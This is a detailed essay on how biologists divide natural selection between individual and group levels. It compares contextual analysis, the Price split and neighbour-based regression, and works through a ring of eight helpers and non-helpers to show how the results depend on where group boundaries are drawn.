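Critics of contextual analysis point to soft selection, in which every group leaves the same number of offspring but its members compete for shares of that number. Okasha's example has five groups of ten organisms, some large and some small, and each group leaves 20 offspring. Large organisms produce a disproportionate share of the offspring, so a small organism does better the more small companions it has. The frequency of small organisms falls from 0.50 to 0.29. The between-group part of the Price split is zero because the groups leave equal numbers of offspring, but the regression gives a group contribution of +0.14 and an individual contribution of −0.35.

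Okasha thinks contextual analysis is better on balance, because it tests whether the group affects an individual's fitness beyond the effect of the individual's own trait. He doesn't regard the argument as conclusive, since either side can stipulate what "group selection" means. His companion paper, *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (2004), compares three methods of dividing selection and finds none wholly satisfactory.

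Thies and Watson argue that the right choice depends on the organisms, because each method makes a different causal assumption. Contextual analysis assumes that an individual's trait adds a fixed amount to its fitness whatever group it is in, which means that individuals compete across the whole population. The Price split assumes that the trait affects how well the individual competes with its group-mates, so only its difference from the group mean matters.

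They also point out, following Heisler and Damuth, that a regression on z − Z and Z reproduces the Price split. For the true pairs, the two methods and the neighbour approach are three ways of writing one equation:

| Variables | Equation | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| own trait minus pair mean; pair mean | w = 2 − 3(z − Z) + Z | −0.375 and +0.125 |
| own trait; pair mean | w = 2 − 3z + 4Z | −0.75 and +0.5 |
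| own trait; partner's trait | w = 2 − z + 2p | −0.25 and 0 |

All three equations give every individual's fitness exactly, so more observations of the same kind could not help us choose between them. Thies and Watson instead propose an experiment, using the example of the water strider, an insect that lives on the surface of streams. Aggressive males get more matings, but females leave patches where the males are aggressive, which lowers the fitness of every male there. An experimenter could stop females from leaving. If a male's fitness then no longer depended on the average aggression of his patch, contextual analysis would be the right method. If it still did, because males were competing for the females on the patch, the Price split would be the right method.

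The experiment could decide between the methods for a given set of patches, but it does not determine where one patch ends. Thies and Watson take the groups as given and assume that they don't overlap. They also assume that individual and group effects add up, which they call a gross simplification. If help were worth more to a helper than to a non-helper, for example, the equation would need a term in z × Z, which would belong to neither the individual nor the group level alone.

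Okasha says explicitly that both methods presume someone has already divided the population into groups. But he also suggests that contextual analysis can help diagnose whether groups exist, if a group is a set of individuals who affect one another's fitness. The suggestion works in one direction, because when fitness is linear in the trait and the sample is large, b2 should be close to zero if nobody interacts. A nonzero b2 is much weaker evidence that the observer has found the right groups. The blocks of four give b2 = 2.67 although each contains two pairs that do not affect each other, and collecting more rings of the same kind would not change that figure.

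The methods can disagree even when nobody disputes the group boundaries. Okasha applies both methods to genes inside organisms, treating each organism as a group of two gene copies. Suppose organisms with genes AA, AB and BB leave 16, 12 and 8 gametes, and 8 of the 12 from an AB organism carry A. Each copy of A then leaves 8 descendants and each copy of B leaves 4, whatever organism it is in. Contextual analysis therefore attributes all the selection to the genes, although the organisms differ in fitness. Okasha finds this implausible, but he doubts that genes in organisms are similar enough to organisms in groups for this to count against using the method on the latter.

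Jeler (2015), in *Is there such a thing as "group selection" in the contextual analysis framework*, goes further and denies that the group contribution measures a group-level process. On his account, it measures the effect of different types living in different surroundings, which is still selection among individuals. If he is right, the name "group selection" is misleading, but the boundary problem remains because a biologist must still decide how far each individual's surroundings extend.

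### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers call a similar difficulty the modifiable areal unit problem. Officials can redraw census areas and political districts, and Wong (2004) explains in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* that different boundaries produce different data sets. Gehlke and Biehl described aspects of the problem in 1934, and Openshaw and Taylor named it in 1979. Their study used the 99 counties of Iowa, where the correlation between the Republican share of the vote and the share of elderly residents was about 0.35. Merging the counties into a few large districts in different ways could make this correlation much stronger or turn it negative, although *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a study of simulated maps, notes that their results clustered near the original value. The same study cites a correlation that Robinson published in 1950, which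 was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for US states and 0.946 for the larger census divisions, and it divides the covariance into parts between and within areas, as Price did. A geographer with only area averages lacks the part within areas, so the measured relationship changes with the map. If a biologist has measured every individual, the total stays the same and only its division between levels changes.

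*The modifiable areal unit problem in political science* recommends that researchers who cannot justify one set of areas as uniquely valid check whether a result holds across several. The outcome depends on which sets they include. In the ring, contextual analysis shows group selection favouring helping and individual selection opposing it for both the true pairs and the blocks of four. This result would no longer hold across every set if the researcher added the pairing of 3 with 8, 4 with 7, 1 with 5 and 2 with 6.

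## Defining a group by who affects whose fitness

Both methods require someone to specify first which individuals belong to which group. The most common proposal is to define groups by fitness effects, so that members of a group affect one another's fitness with respect to some trait and outsiders do not. This definition would count the four true pairs in the ring as groups and exclude the shifted pairs, whose members have no effect on each other.

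### Two versions of the rule

Uyenoyama and Feldman (1980), in *Theories of kin and group selection*, defined a group as the smallest collection of individuals in which fitness does not depend on the make-up of any other group. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, in *Unto Others* (1998), defined it as a set of individuals who influence one another's fitness with respect to a certain trait but not the fitness of anyone outside the set. Such a set is called a fitness-defined group.

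Both definitions require more than that outsiders have no effect. No help leaves the block (1–4), so it meets that requirement, as does the whole ring. Uyenoyama and Feldman exclude the block because they require the smallest such collection, and (1,2) and (3,4) each qualify separately. Sober and Wilson exclude it because 1 and 3 do not influence each other. The two definitions can disagree. If a and b affect each other, and so do b and c, but a and c do not, the smallest isolated collection is {a,b,c}. This is a group under Uyenoyama and Feldman's definition but not under a strict reading of Sober and Wilson's, because a and c do not influence each other.

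Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, sets out the conditions that fitness effects must meet to divide a population into separate groups. Each individual's character must affect its own fitness. If a affects b, b must affect a. If a affects b and b affects c, a must affect c. He allows approximations, such as groups with strong internal effects and slight overlap at the edges.

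An individual counts as affecting another's fitness if a change in its character would change the other's fitness. Individuals 5 and 6 are both non-helpers, but each would leave two more offspring if the other helped, so they form a group.

Godfrey-Smith also specifies that the rule concerns absolute fitness, the number of offspring. If it concerned relative fitness, everyone would trivially belong to the same group. For example, if individual 3 stopped helping, the ring would leave 19 offspring instead of 20, and individual 6's two offspring would rise from 10% to 10.5% of the total, even though 3 and 6 had no contact. Absolute fitness still depends on when the biologist counts. If the ring has room for only eight adults, the offspring compete for those places, and individual 6 can expect 0.80 surviving offspring if 3 helps and 0.84 if it doesn't. The pairs are therefore the groups if the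 biologist counts offspring at birth, but the whole ring is one group if the biologist counts surviving adults.

The choice of groups also determines whether a trait is altruistic. *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations* (Kerr and Godfrey-Smith 2002) compares two definitions of altruism. Both require carriers of the trait to do worse than non-carriers in every mixed group. Sober and Wilson's definition also requires a group's total output to rise with each extra carrier. Uyenoyama and Feldman's instead requires carriers and non-carriers each to do better when more of their companions are carriers. Helping in the ring meets both definitions if the groups are the true pairs. In a mixed pair the helper leaves 1 offspring and its partner 4, and pairs with no, one and two helpers leave 4, 5 and 6 in total. If the groups are the opposite pairs, helping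 fails the requirement that both definitions share, because individual 1 helps and leaves 3 offspring while its supposed companion, 5, leaves 2.

The definitions give different answers when the helper loses more than the partner gains. If the helper still lost one offspring but the partner gained only half an offspring, pairs with zero, one and two helpers would produce 4, 3.5 and 3 offspring. Helping would still be altruism under Uyenoyama and Feldman's definition, but not under Sober and Wilson's.

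### Different groups for different traits

The rule applies to one trait at a time, so an individual can belong to several groups at once. Suppose individual 1 also gives warning calls, which don't reduce its own number of offspring and add two offspring to each of 2, 3 and 4. A call from any of those three would do the same for the rest of the block, and no call can be heard in the other block. Individual 1 then belongs to the pair (1,2) for helping and to the block (1–4) for calling.

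The rule can therefore assign a partition to each trait, but an individual has only one number of offspring, which includes the effects of all its companions' traits. With the calls, individuals 2, 3 and 4 leave 5, 3 and 6 offspring. If a biologist studying helping uses the true pairs, the between part of the Price split is now +0.25, up from +0.125 without the calls, while the within part is still −0.375. Helping has the same effects as before, but three of the four individuals in the caller's block are helpers, compared with one of four in the other. Some of the benefit of calling therefore appears as group selection for helping.

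Contextual analysis has the same problem, and its group coefficient rises from 4 to 5. A biologist who knew about the calls could bring the coefficient back to 4 by adding a variable for the number of callers each individual hears. The regression would then use pairs as the groups for one trait and blocks for the other. So even the right groups for one trait may give the wrong amount of group selection, unless the biologist also knows which other traits matter and how far their effects reach.

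### Glymour's argument

The rule is clear enough when the biologist already knows who affects whose fitness. Bruce Glymour (2017), in *Cross-Unit Causation and the Identity of Groups*, argues that most theories of group selection require real groups but define them in a way that makes their reality impossible to test with observational data, meaning data collected without changing anything in the population.

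A standard data set has one row for each individual, with that individual's trait and fitness. The trait of individual a and the fitness of individual b are therefore in different rows, so a regression can detect an effect of a on b only if b's row includes a variable that depends on a's trait. That variable is usually the group mean of the trait, which researchers can calculate only after proposing who belongs to the group.

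Suppose individual a's trait affects b's fitness, c interacts with neither, and a biologist proposes {a,b,c} as a group. A change in a's trait changes both the mean trait of the three and b's fitness, so fitness depends on the mean. A change in c's trait would also change that mean, so if individuals form a group whenever fitness depends on their mean trait, c is a member too. The same argument applies to {a,b,c,d} and to every larger set, up to the whole population.

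The coefficient stays the same as irrelevant individuals dilute the mean, so the biologist cannot use it to decide where to stop adding them. For example, a population might consist of many groups of n in which every individual has one partner, as in the ring, and group members' traits are uncorrelated. Each unit of the partner's trait adds 2 to an individual's fitness. If the trait has variance V, the mean trait of the individual's n − 1 companions has variance V/(n − 1), and its covariance with the individual's fitness is 2V/(n − 1). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a coefficient of 2 for every n.

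If the mean includes the individual itself, the coefficient is

b2 = 2n / (n − 1)

This is 4 for pairs and 2.67 for groups of four, the same values as in the ring. For groups of ten it is 2.22, and for groups of a hundred 2.02. In groups of n, the companions' mean explains only 1/(n − 1) of the variation in fitness that partners cause, so a biologist needs more data to detect the effect in larger groups. With enough data, the result will still be positive, even in groups of a hundred where each individual interacts with one of its 99 companions.

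A defender of the rule can answer that a nonzero coefficient on the mean is only evidence that individuals affect one another's fitness and so belong to the same group. This answer keeps the argument from making the whole population one group, but the evidence is weak, because a few strongly interacting pairs can produce a positive coefficient in a large set whose other members don't interact.

The blocks of four are a small example. Each block contains six possible pairs, of which only two interact, and yet the group coefficient is clearly positive. In larger groups the mismatch can be much worse. Here are three kinds of group of ten, again with uncorrelated traits:

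| Who affects whom | Interacting pairs, out of 45 | Fitness gained per unit of one companion's trait | Coefficient of the companions' mean trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affects everyone | 45 | 0.22 | 2 |
| Five separate pairs | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| One pair and eight bystanders | 1 | 10 | 2 |

The coefficient measures how much an average member gains in total from its companions, but not how many companions contribute to that gain. Only the first row describes a fitness-defined group of ten, and a biologist who has only the coefficient has no reason to prefer that row to the others.

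### Testing every pair

The biologist could test each possible effect separately instead of using the group mean. Since a may affect b without b affecting a, a population of n individuals needs one test for each ordered pair, or n² − n tests. The ring needs 56 tests, and the biologist has eight observations. A population of a hundred needs 9,900 tests on a hundred observations. Enlarging the population makes the problem worse, because the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of individuals, while the number of observations grows only in proportion to it.

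Each test also relies on very little data. To learn whether individual 3 affects individual 4's fitness, the biologist has only one trait value for 3 and one lifetime total of offspring for 4. These two numbers don't show how many offspring 4 would have had with a different companion.

Suppose some repeated measurement, such as food eaten per day, made the tests possible. In a population of a hundred that lives in pairs, 100 of the ordered pairs have real effects and 9,800 do not. At the usual 5% threshold, about 490 tests would give false positives, nearly five times the number of real effects. All hundred individuals would then almost certainly form one group under Uyenoyama and Feldman's rule, because the false links would connect every pair to others. A stricter threshold would remove most of the false links, but it would also miss more of the real ones, and a missed link can split a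 group.

Comparing whole partitions by how well they fit is no easier. Twenty individuals can form pairs in 654,729,075 ways, and many of these will fit one generation's births well by chance. Even in the ring, which has no chance variation, four pairings fit perfectly.

### Small groups and observed behaviour

Many of the groups that biologists discuss are small, and members of a small group tend to interact with most of the others. Nestlings in one nest, for example, all compete for the same food and keep one another warm. In such groups, a positive coefficient is less likely to come from a few strongly interacting pairs among members who otherwise don't interact, and this is impossible in a group of two because it has only one pair.

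This reply helps with nests, but it weakens quickly as groups grow. A positive coefficient that isn't due to chance or an unmeasured cause shows only that at least one pair interacts. That is one of three pairs in a group of three, one of six in a group of four and one of 45 in a group of ten. Even in the blocks of four, which are small, two-thirds of the pairs do not interact. The reply also requires evidence from outside the regression that most members interact.

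Direct observation is the natural source of evidence about who affects whose fitness. A biologist who repeatedly sees animal 3 feed animal 4, and never sees it feed any other animal, has good reason to put the two in the same group before counting their offspring. Observation also avoids much of the shortage of data in pairwise tests, because a biologist can watch the same two animals hundreds of times but can count each one's lifetime offspring only once.

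Observed behaviour is still a substitute for effects on fitness. It can suggest effects that don't exist and miss ones that do. Two animals may groom each other daily without either leaving more offspring as a result. Others may never meet and yet affect each other's fitness by eating the same food or passing on a disease. Bacteria that share iron-collecting molecules show no behaviour towards one another that an observer could score. An observer of the ring would also miss the pair (5,6), where no help passes, but treating 5 and 6 as singletons leaves both parts of the Price split unchanged because they have the same trait and the same fitness.

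A regression can also miss effects on fitness that an observer may see. *Phenotypic and Evolutionary Consequences of Social Behaviours* points out that individuals can affect one another's fitness by changing one another's traits. Suppose that an aggressive animal makes its neighbour timid, and that timid animals eat less and leave fewer offspring. If a biologist studying timidity includes it in the regression as the neighbour's own trait, the regression holds timidity constant and the estimate leaves out the aggressor's effect. The group coefficient could then be zero even though one animal is reducing the other's fitness.

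A biologist who relies on observation would therefore want at least some measurements linking the behaviour to offspring. In the late 1990s, Wolf, Brodie and Moore noted in *Interacting Phenotypes and the Evolutionary Process. II. Selection Resulting from Social Interactions* that few studies had measured the force of selection arising from social interactions, although theories of social evolution depend heavily on it.

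### Experiments on who affects whom

Glymour's argument does not rule out experiments, which philosophers had already proposed for a related problem. Lloyd (1986), in *Evaluation of Evidence in Group Selection Debates*, discusses Sober's example of six populations, each with members of a single height, from one foot to six feet. The six-foot population sends out the most colonies. This could be because tall individuals do well anywhere, or because any individual does well in a group with a high average height. We cannot tell which from the records, because each individual's height equals its population's average, just as each individual's trait equals the group mean in the shifted pairs.

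Sober proposed rearranging the individuals into groups of mixed height and comparing six-footers in groups with different average heights. If they do equally well everywhere, their own height explains their success, and if they do better in taller groups, the group matters. Sober presented this as an alternative to statistical definitions of the unit of selection. Lloyd replies that the mixed groups supply exactly the data the statistical test lacked, so the experiment completes the test rather than replacing it. Her reply seems right, and it means that the experiment provides new observations but no new way of interpreting them.

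Rearranging individuals works well for testing whether companions matter, but poorly for identifying who the companions were before the experiment. If an experimenter takes individuals 2 and 3 from the ring and houses them together, they may well begin to help each other. That would show that they can form a group, but not that they were already one before they were moved.

To find existing boundaries, the experimenter has to change one individual's trait and leave everyone in place. Suppose individual 3 stops helping. Its number of offspring rises from 1 to 2, individual 4's falls from 4 to 2, and the other six individuals have as many as before. This change tests individual 3's effect on all seven others, so eight such changes, one for each individual, cover all 56 ordered pairs. Removing individual 3 would be a different experiment, because its absence might also free food or space for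 animals that its helping didn't affect.

Offspring numbers vary by chance, so the experimenter needs many copies of the population. The experimenter could set up several tanks, each with the same eight places, and assign helpers and non-helpers to places at random. For each place, a regression of the occupant's offspring number on the traits in all eight places has nine unknowns, including the constant. The experiment would need at least ten tanks, and far more if offspring numbers vary a lot by chance. Adding tanks leaves the number of possible effects of one occupant on another at 56, whereas in the observational case every added individual brings new effects to test.

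This design assumes that every tank has the same pattern of interactions between places. The assumption is reasonable for plants in pots or animals fixed to a surface, but much less so for animals that choose their company, since a helper may lose its partner when it stops helping. The measured effect of the change would then include the effect of losing the partner, and the group boundary would have moved during the test.

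Some experimenters assign animals to groups themselves, so they know who is in each one. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* compares selection in groups of related and unrelated birds. Such an experiment can show how selection works in the assigned groups, but not where the boundaries lie in a wild flock.

So experiments answer Glymour's objection where a biologist can change a trait in place and repeat the change often enough. In other cases, the rule defines groups that biologists may be unable to identify from the available data. Glymour thinks the alternatives require or invite nominalism about groups, which many theorists reject. Even a complete and accurate list of effects yields separate groups only if the effects form separate clusters, as they do in the ring. If each individual affected both of its neighbours, the same experiment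 would still reveal every effect, but they would link all eight individuals in one chain.

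## Populations in which interactions overlap

Overlapping chains of interaction are common in nature. A plant competes with the plants beside it, each of those competes with others farther along, and there may be no gap between one set of competitors and the next. Godfrey-Smith calls such populations neighbour-structured. He contrasts them with group-structured populations, in which individuals fall into separate sets and each affects all the others in its set. Most real populations combine the two patterns.

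Theorists long treated neighbour-structured populations as secondary, partly because the mathematics is harder. If offspring settle near their parents, selection in one generation changes who lives beside whom in the next, so researchers often have to rely on computer simulation. Godfrey-Smith avoids this with a simplified model in which the population structure lasts only one generation. Individuals settle, affect their neighbours and reproduce, and then all the offspring mix in a common pool before settling themselves.

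### A ring in which everyone has two neighbours

The ring of eight becomes neighbour-structured if each helper helps on both sides. The traits stay as they were, and so does the cost of helping, but a helper now adds one offspring to each of its two neighbours instead of two to a single partner:

fitness = 2 − own trait + number of helping neighbours

| Individual | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
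|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait (1 = helper) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Helping neighbours | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitness | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The eight individuals leave 20 offspring, as before, but 10 of them now come from helpers. The covariance is 10/8 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 0, and helpers stay at 50% of the population.

Helpers keep their share of the population because they occupy adjacent places (8, 1, 2 and 3). On average, a helper has 1.5 helping neighbours and a non-helper has 0.5. The additional helping neighbour gives a helper one more offspring, which offsets the one it loses by helping.

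Helping is still altruism under the definition that Godfrey-Smith proposes for populations without groups. It requires altruists to do worse than others with the same number of altruistic neighbours, and both types to do better as that number rises. A helper leaves 1, 2 or 3 offspring when it has no, one or two helping neighbours, and a non-helper leaves 2, 3 or 4. Altruism can therefore survive in a population without groups, and it could spread if clustering were slightly tighter or if helping reduced a helper's own offspring by slightly less. Godfrey-Smith concludes that strong forms of altruism depend on altruists meeting one another more often than others meet them, which can happen with or without group boundaries. John Maynard Smith had used the same distinction in 1976 to argue that kin selection is not always a form of group selection.

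### Why these interactions do not define groups

Godfrey-Smith takes his three conditions on fitness effects from the logic of group membership. The conditions are reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity, and a relation that meets all three, such as "is in the same group as", is an equivalence relation. Every equivalence relation divides a population into separate sets, and every such division defines an equivalence relation. A single biological relation can therefore determine group membership only if it meets all three conditions.

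In the new ring, the relation "affects the fitness of" is reflexive, because each individual's trait changes its own number of offspring, and symmetric, because help can pass both ways between neighbours. But it isn't transitive, because 1 affects 2 and 2 affects 3, but 1 does not affect 3. For the same reason, it isn't transitive on a square grid where each individual affects the four beside it.

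Other populations can fail a different condition, symmetry. Godfrey-Smith discusses such a case in his 2008 paper *Varieties of population structure and the levels of selection*. Plants on a dry slope would be a simple example, if each takes water that would otherwise reach the plant below it and loses nothing to that plant.

One way to restore transitivity is to count indirect effects, so that individuals belong to the same group whenever a chain of interactions connects them. All eight members of the ring then form one group, as would everyone on the grid. With only one group, there can be no selection between groups.

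Another way to draw the groups is to make each individual the centre of its own. On the grid, these groups are crosses of five. Each individual is at the centre of one cross and on an arm of four others, so its offspring count towards the output of five groups. Godfrey-Smith also points out that three of the four neighbours of an individual on an arm are outside the cross, so the output of a cross depends heavily on individuals who do not belong to it. He thinks one might recover a formal split of selection this way, but that it would be highly artificial and would give up the idea of competing groups.

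He concludes that multilevel selection requires groups that are not arbitrary, "or at least an approximation to this situation". In a purely neighbour-structured population, other individuals are part of each individual's environment, and he thinks biologists should describe selection there in individual terms. He presents non-arbitrary grouping as a necessary condition, so meeting it does not by itself show that group selection is at work.

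### How much overlap is too much

Nothing stops an observer from imposing a partition anyway. In fact, anyone who wants to use the Price split on groups that overlap slightly has to do so. Godfrey-Smith describes this as cleaning up the partition. In the new ring, two ways of cleaning up have an equal claim:

| Partition | Between part | Within part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2), (3,4), (5,6), (7,8) | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
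| (2,3), (4,5), (6,7), (8,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each pairing places four of the eight links between neighbours within groups and the other four between groups. An observer using the first pairing would report that group selection for helping exactly balances individual selection against it. With the second pairing, the observer would report no selection at either level, because all four pairs have a mean fitness of 2.5 and none contains both types.

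Godfrey-Smith accepts groups with strong internal effects and some overlap, but does not say how much overlap is too much. A ring intermediate between the old and new versions shows why the limit can't come from the split itself. In this ring, a helper gives x offspring to its original partner and 2 − x to its other neighbour. All the help stays inside the pairs (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) and (7,8) if x is 2, and half of it does if x is 1.

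| Help that stays in the original pairs | x | Between part, original pairs | Between part, shifted pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | +0.125 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 1.8 | +0.125 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 75% | 1.5 | +0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.125 | 0 | 0 |

Few biologists would object to treating the original pairs as groups when 90% of the help is inside them. At 50%, there is no reason to prefer them to the shifted pairs. But the between part for the original pairs is +0.125 throughout, so an observer who had chosen them could not tell from it that the choice had become arbitrary.

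### Groups with blurred edges

David Sloan Wilson holds that such populations still have groups. His 1975 paper already included continuous trait groups, each centred on one individual. In *Master Class*, a published conversation with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, he defends this broad use of the word, arguing that social interactions make a group whether or not an observer can see one. Siblings who direct a trait only at one another form a group for that trait, whether they do so because distance keeps them apart from others or because they recognise their kin. Wilson says that discrete boundaries are prominent in the theoretical literature because they make the mathematics tractable. He adds that Wynne-Edwards described some populations that had no sharp boundaries.

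Wilson is probably right about why modellers like discrete groups, but his reply does not provide a way to calculate selection between groups without clear boundaries. He says group selection occurs when a trait spreads despite being at a disadvantage locally, because groups with more of it contribute more to the whole population. In the new ring, "locally" is clear because each individual has two neighbours, but "groups with more of it" is undefined until someone decides which sets of individuals to compare.

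In the same conversation, Birch objects that Wilson's definition is too broad, because it would count two animals that interact once and never meet again as a group. He prefers to reserve "group selection" for cases with reasonably stable, well-bounded groups, and to treat boundedness as a matter of degree. Birch (2017) develops this position in *Kin Selection, Group Selection, and the Varieties of Population Structure*, where he holds that kin selection and group selection occur in populations whose structures differ by degree.

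Birch (2019), in *Are kin and group selection rivals or friends?*, places populations in a "K-G space". The blog post *Once more, kin selection and group selection* (2019) reproduces his definitions of the axes. K measures how far kinship explains the genetic similarity between individuals who interact. It is 1 if they are as similar across the whole genome as they are at the gene in question, and 0 if they are similar only at that gene. G is 1 if social groups are fully discrete and isolated from each other for long periods, and 0 if the population has no structure. Plants whose seeds fall close by would have a high K and a low G, so Birch would describe selection among them as kin selection. He thinks many apparent disputes about kin and group selection are really about where a population lies in this space.

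Birch suggests measuring G with quantities from network theory, averaged over a generation. One is the clustering coefficient, the proportion of pairs of an individual's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other. It has the desired values of 1 in separate groups of five in which everyone interacts, and 0 on Godfrey-Smith's grid and in the new ring.

The coefficient is less satisfactory when the ring is changed slightly. If each individual interacted with the two nearest on each side, half the pairs among its four neighbours would also be neighbours of each other. The coefficient would then be 0.5, although this ring has no more boundaries than the other. In the original ring, whose groups are about as discrete as groups can be, each individual has only one neighbour, so there are no pairs of neighbours to check and the coefficient is undefined. Birch also mentions relative density,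 which compares the links inside a cluster with those that leave it. This measure works well for groups of two, but someone has to propose the clusters first. Birch asks only for "an appropriate measure", so these cases do not refute his account, but they show that choosing the measure takes some care.

G measures how well bounded the groups in a population are, whereas the Price split measures how much of the covariance lies between them. A biologist who found that G was 0.4 would know to treat any estimate of group selection with caution, but would still have to choose a partition to calculate one.

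### Dividing membership into shares

Godfrey-Smith wrote in 2006 that he knew of no attempt to calculate differences between and within groups for a purely neighbour-structured population. The calculation is possible if each individual counts as a partial member of several groups, with shares that add up to one.

In the ring, the groups could be the eight triples of an individual and its two neighbours. Each individual then belongs to the triple centred on itself and the two centred on its neighbours, with a third of its membership in each. The Price split still holds. To show this, each individual's trait and fitness can be written on three slips of paper, each with a weight of one-third, and one slip put in the pile for each of its triples. Each of the 24 slips is in only one of the eight piles, so the piles partition the slips. Each individual's slips have a total weight of one, so the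 slips have the same weighted means and covariance as the individuals. The derivation of the split therefore applies to the slips unchanged.

| Centre of triple | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trait | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Mean fitness | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.67 |

The products of mean trait and mean fitness average 1.306. Subtracting 0.5 × 2.5 gives a between-group part of +0.056. The covariance is −0.111 inside the triples centred on 3, 4, 7 and 8, and 0 inside the other four, so the within-group part is −0.056. The two parts add up to the correct total of 0.

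Shares also correct for counting individuals more than once. In the full set of triples, everyone appears equally often, so counting each appearance as a whole individual would leave the averages unchanged. When some individuals are in more groups than others, this way of counting can distort the averages. Suppose an observer overlooked the triples centred on 5 and 6 and counted every appearance in the remaining six triples as a whole individual. Helpers would then account for two-thirds of the appearances, and the two parts would add up to −0.037. Weighting each individual's appearances to sum to one would bring the total back to 0.

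This makes the arithmetic work for any pattern of overlap, but the result still depends on the observer's choice of groups and shares. If the groups are all eight pairs of neighbours, with half of each individual's membership in each of its two pairs, the between part is +0.0625, the average of the +0.125 and 0 given by the two separate pairings. If the groups are the triples again, but with half of each individual's membership in its own triple and a quarter in each of the other two, the between part is also +0.0625. The ring does not determine whether the shares should be thirds or halves and quarters.

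Shares do not produce separate competing groups, either. The triples (1,2,3) and (2,3,4) have two members in common, so much of the output of one is also output of the other, and neither could replace the other as one tribe might replace a rival. A triple's fitness also depends on outsiders. If individual 1 stopped helping, individual 2 would leave 2 offspring instead of 3, and the mean fitness of (2,3,4) would fall from 2.67 to 2.33 without any change in its members' traits. Godfrey-Smith's objection to the crosses on the grid therefore applies to the triples too, even after shares correct the counting.

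### Measuring the effects of neighbours

A biologist can avoid groups altogether by using regression to relate each individual's fitness to its own trait and its neighbours' traits. In the new ring this recovers the fitness rule exactly, with a coefficient of −1 for the individual's own trait and +1 for the number of helping neighbours, h. The covariance splits into

−1 × Var(z) + 1 × Cov(h, z) = −0.25 + 0.25 = 0

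The individual contribution is the fitness that helpers lose by helping. The other contribution is positive because helpers tend to live beside other helpers. The calculation doesn't require dividing the ring into groups.

Lion, Jansen and Day, in *Evolution in structured populations*, give a general version of this formula. Each individual pays a cost C for helping and receives a benefit B from each of n others, which may be larger for some than for others. The direction of selection depends on the sign of

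−C + B₁R₁ + B₂R₂ + … + BₙRₙ

Each R is the slope of a neighbour's trait on the individual's own trait, so it measures how alike the two tend to be. In the ring, C is 1, both B's are 1 and both R's are 0.5, so the sum is −1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The formula is a form of Hamilton's rule, the condition for altruism to spread in kin selection theory. It assumes that effects on fitness are additive and that every individual has the same number and kinds of neighbours, although the paper mentions extensions that relax the second assumption.

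Lion and colleagues treat the group split as a special case. If an individual has the same relation to all n others, the n + 1 individuals can count as a group, and the same quantity also splits into within-group and between-group parts. They say that the multilevel method applies only if a biologist can identify the groups unambiguously. Lehtonen shows that social evolution models are easy to convert between kin selection, multilevel selection, contextual analysis and the neighbour approach. But if Lion and colleagues are right, converting a model of the new ring to the multilevel form would require adding groups that the ring does not have.

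The neighbour method still requires a decision about who the neighbours are. An observer who recorded only each individual's neighbour with the next lower number (8, for individual 1) would get contributions of −0.083 and +0.083 instead of −0.25 and +0.25. Helpers are more likely than non-helpers to have a helper on the unrecorded side, so the regression attributes part of that neighbour's help to the individual's own trait, and helpers appear to lose a third of an offspring by helping instead of one. The recorded neighbour's coefficient also falls, from 1 to two-thirds, because among individuals of the same type in this ring, those with a helper on one side are less likely to have one on the other. The method therefore replaces the decision about where groups end with one about how far each individual's neighbourhood extends. This is often easier to decide, because each individual can have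 a different neighbourhood.

### Whether the neighbours' contribution is group selection

Biologists and philosophers disagree about what to call the +0.25. Leonard Nunney's 1985 paper *Group selection, altruism, and structured-deme models* was an early study of neighbour-structured populations, which most work neglected. According to Godfrey-Smith, Nunney attributed altruists' success there to a force between groups that outweighs selection within groups, and relied partly on the principle that individual selection alone can't explain altruism. By that principle, the neighbours' contribution is group selection, because helping would decline without it. Godfrey-Smith also reads Okasha as holding that contextual analysis detects a kind of group selection in such populations.

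Godfrey-Smith rejects the principle because selection among individuals can favour altruism if altruists tend to have better surroundings. He thinks people resist this because they equate correlation between neighbours with group selection. *Altruism, group selection and correlated interaction* (2005) examines whether group selection requires such correlation. It warns against inferring the process of group selection from altruism as a product, but cautiously defends a different argument linking group selection to correlated interaction.

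The ring supports Godfrey-Smith's view on at least one point. The shifted pairs all leave the same number of offspring, yet the neighbours' contribution is +0.25. Okasha compared three methods and objected that two of them allow group selection even when groups do not differ in fitness. If the neighbours' contribution is only the effect of an individual's surroundings, this objection does not apply, because nobody is claiming that groups compete. The two sides then disagree about what to call this contribution, since both accept the regression and its result.

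### When offspring stay close to their parents

When offspring stay close to home instead of joining a common pool, neighbours tend to be relatives, which seems to favour altruism. But these relatives also compete with one another for the same places. Wilson illustrates the difference with caterpillars and plants. Caterpillars from a productive group fly away as butterflies and carry its advantage elsewhere, while most of the seeds from a productive patch of plants land in the same patch. He says that local competition can then cancel the collective advantage of altruism. Lion and colleagues report that, in numerous models, limited dispersal does not by itself favour altruism.

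The ring shows the effect if each place in the next generation goes to a random offspring of its present occupant or of one of the two neighbours. Places 1 and 2 then always go to helpers, because their occupants and neighbours are all helpers. Places 3 and 8 go to helpers with probability 5/8, places 4 and 7 with probability 2/7, and places 5 and 6 never do. The expected share of helpers falls from 50% to 47.8%, although every individual leaves as many offspring as before. It falls because helpers leave more offspring where those offspring compete mostly with the offspring of other helpers.

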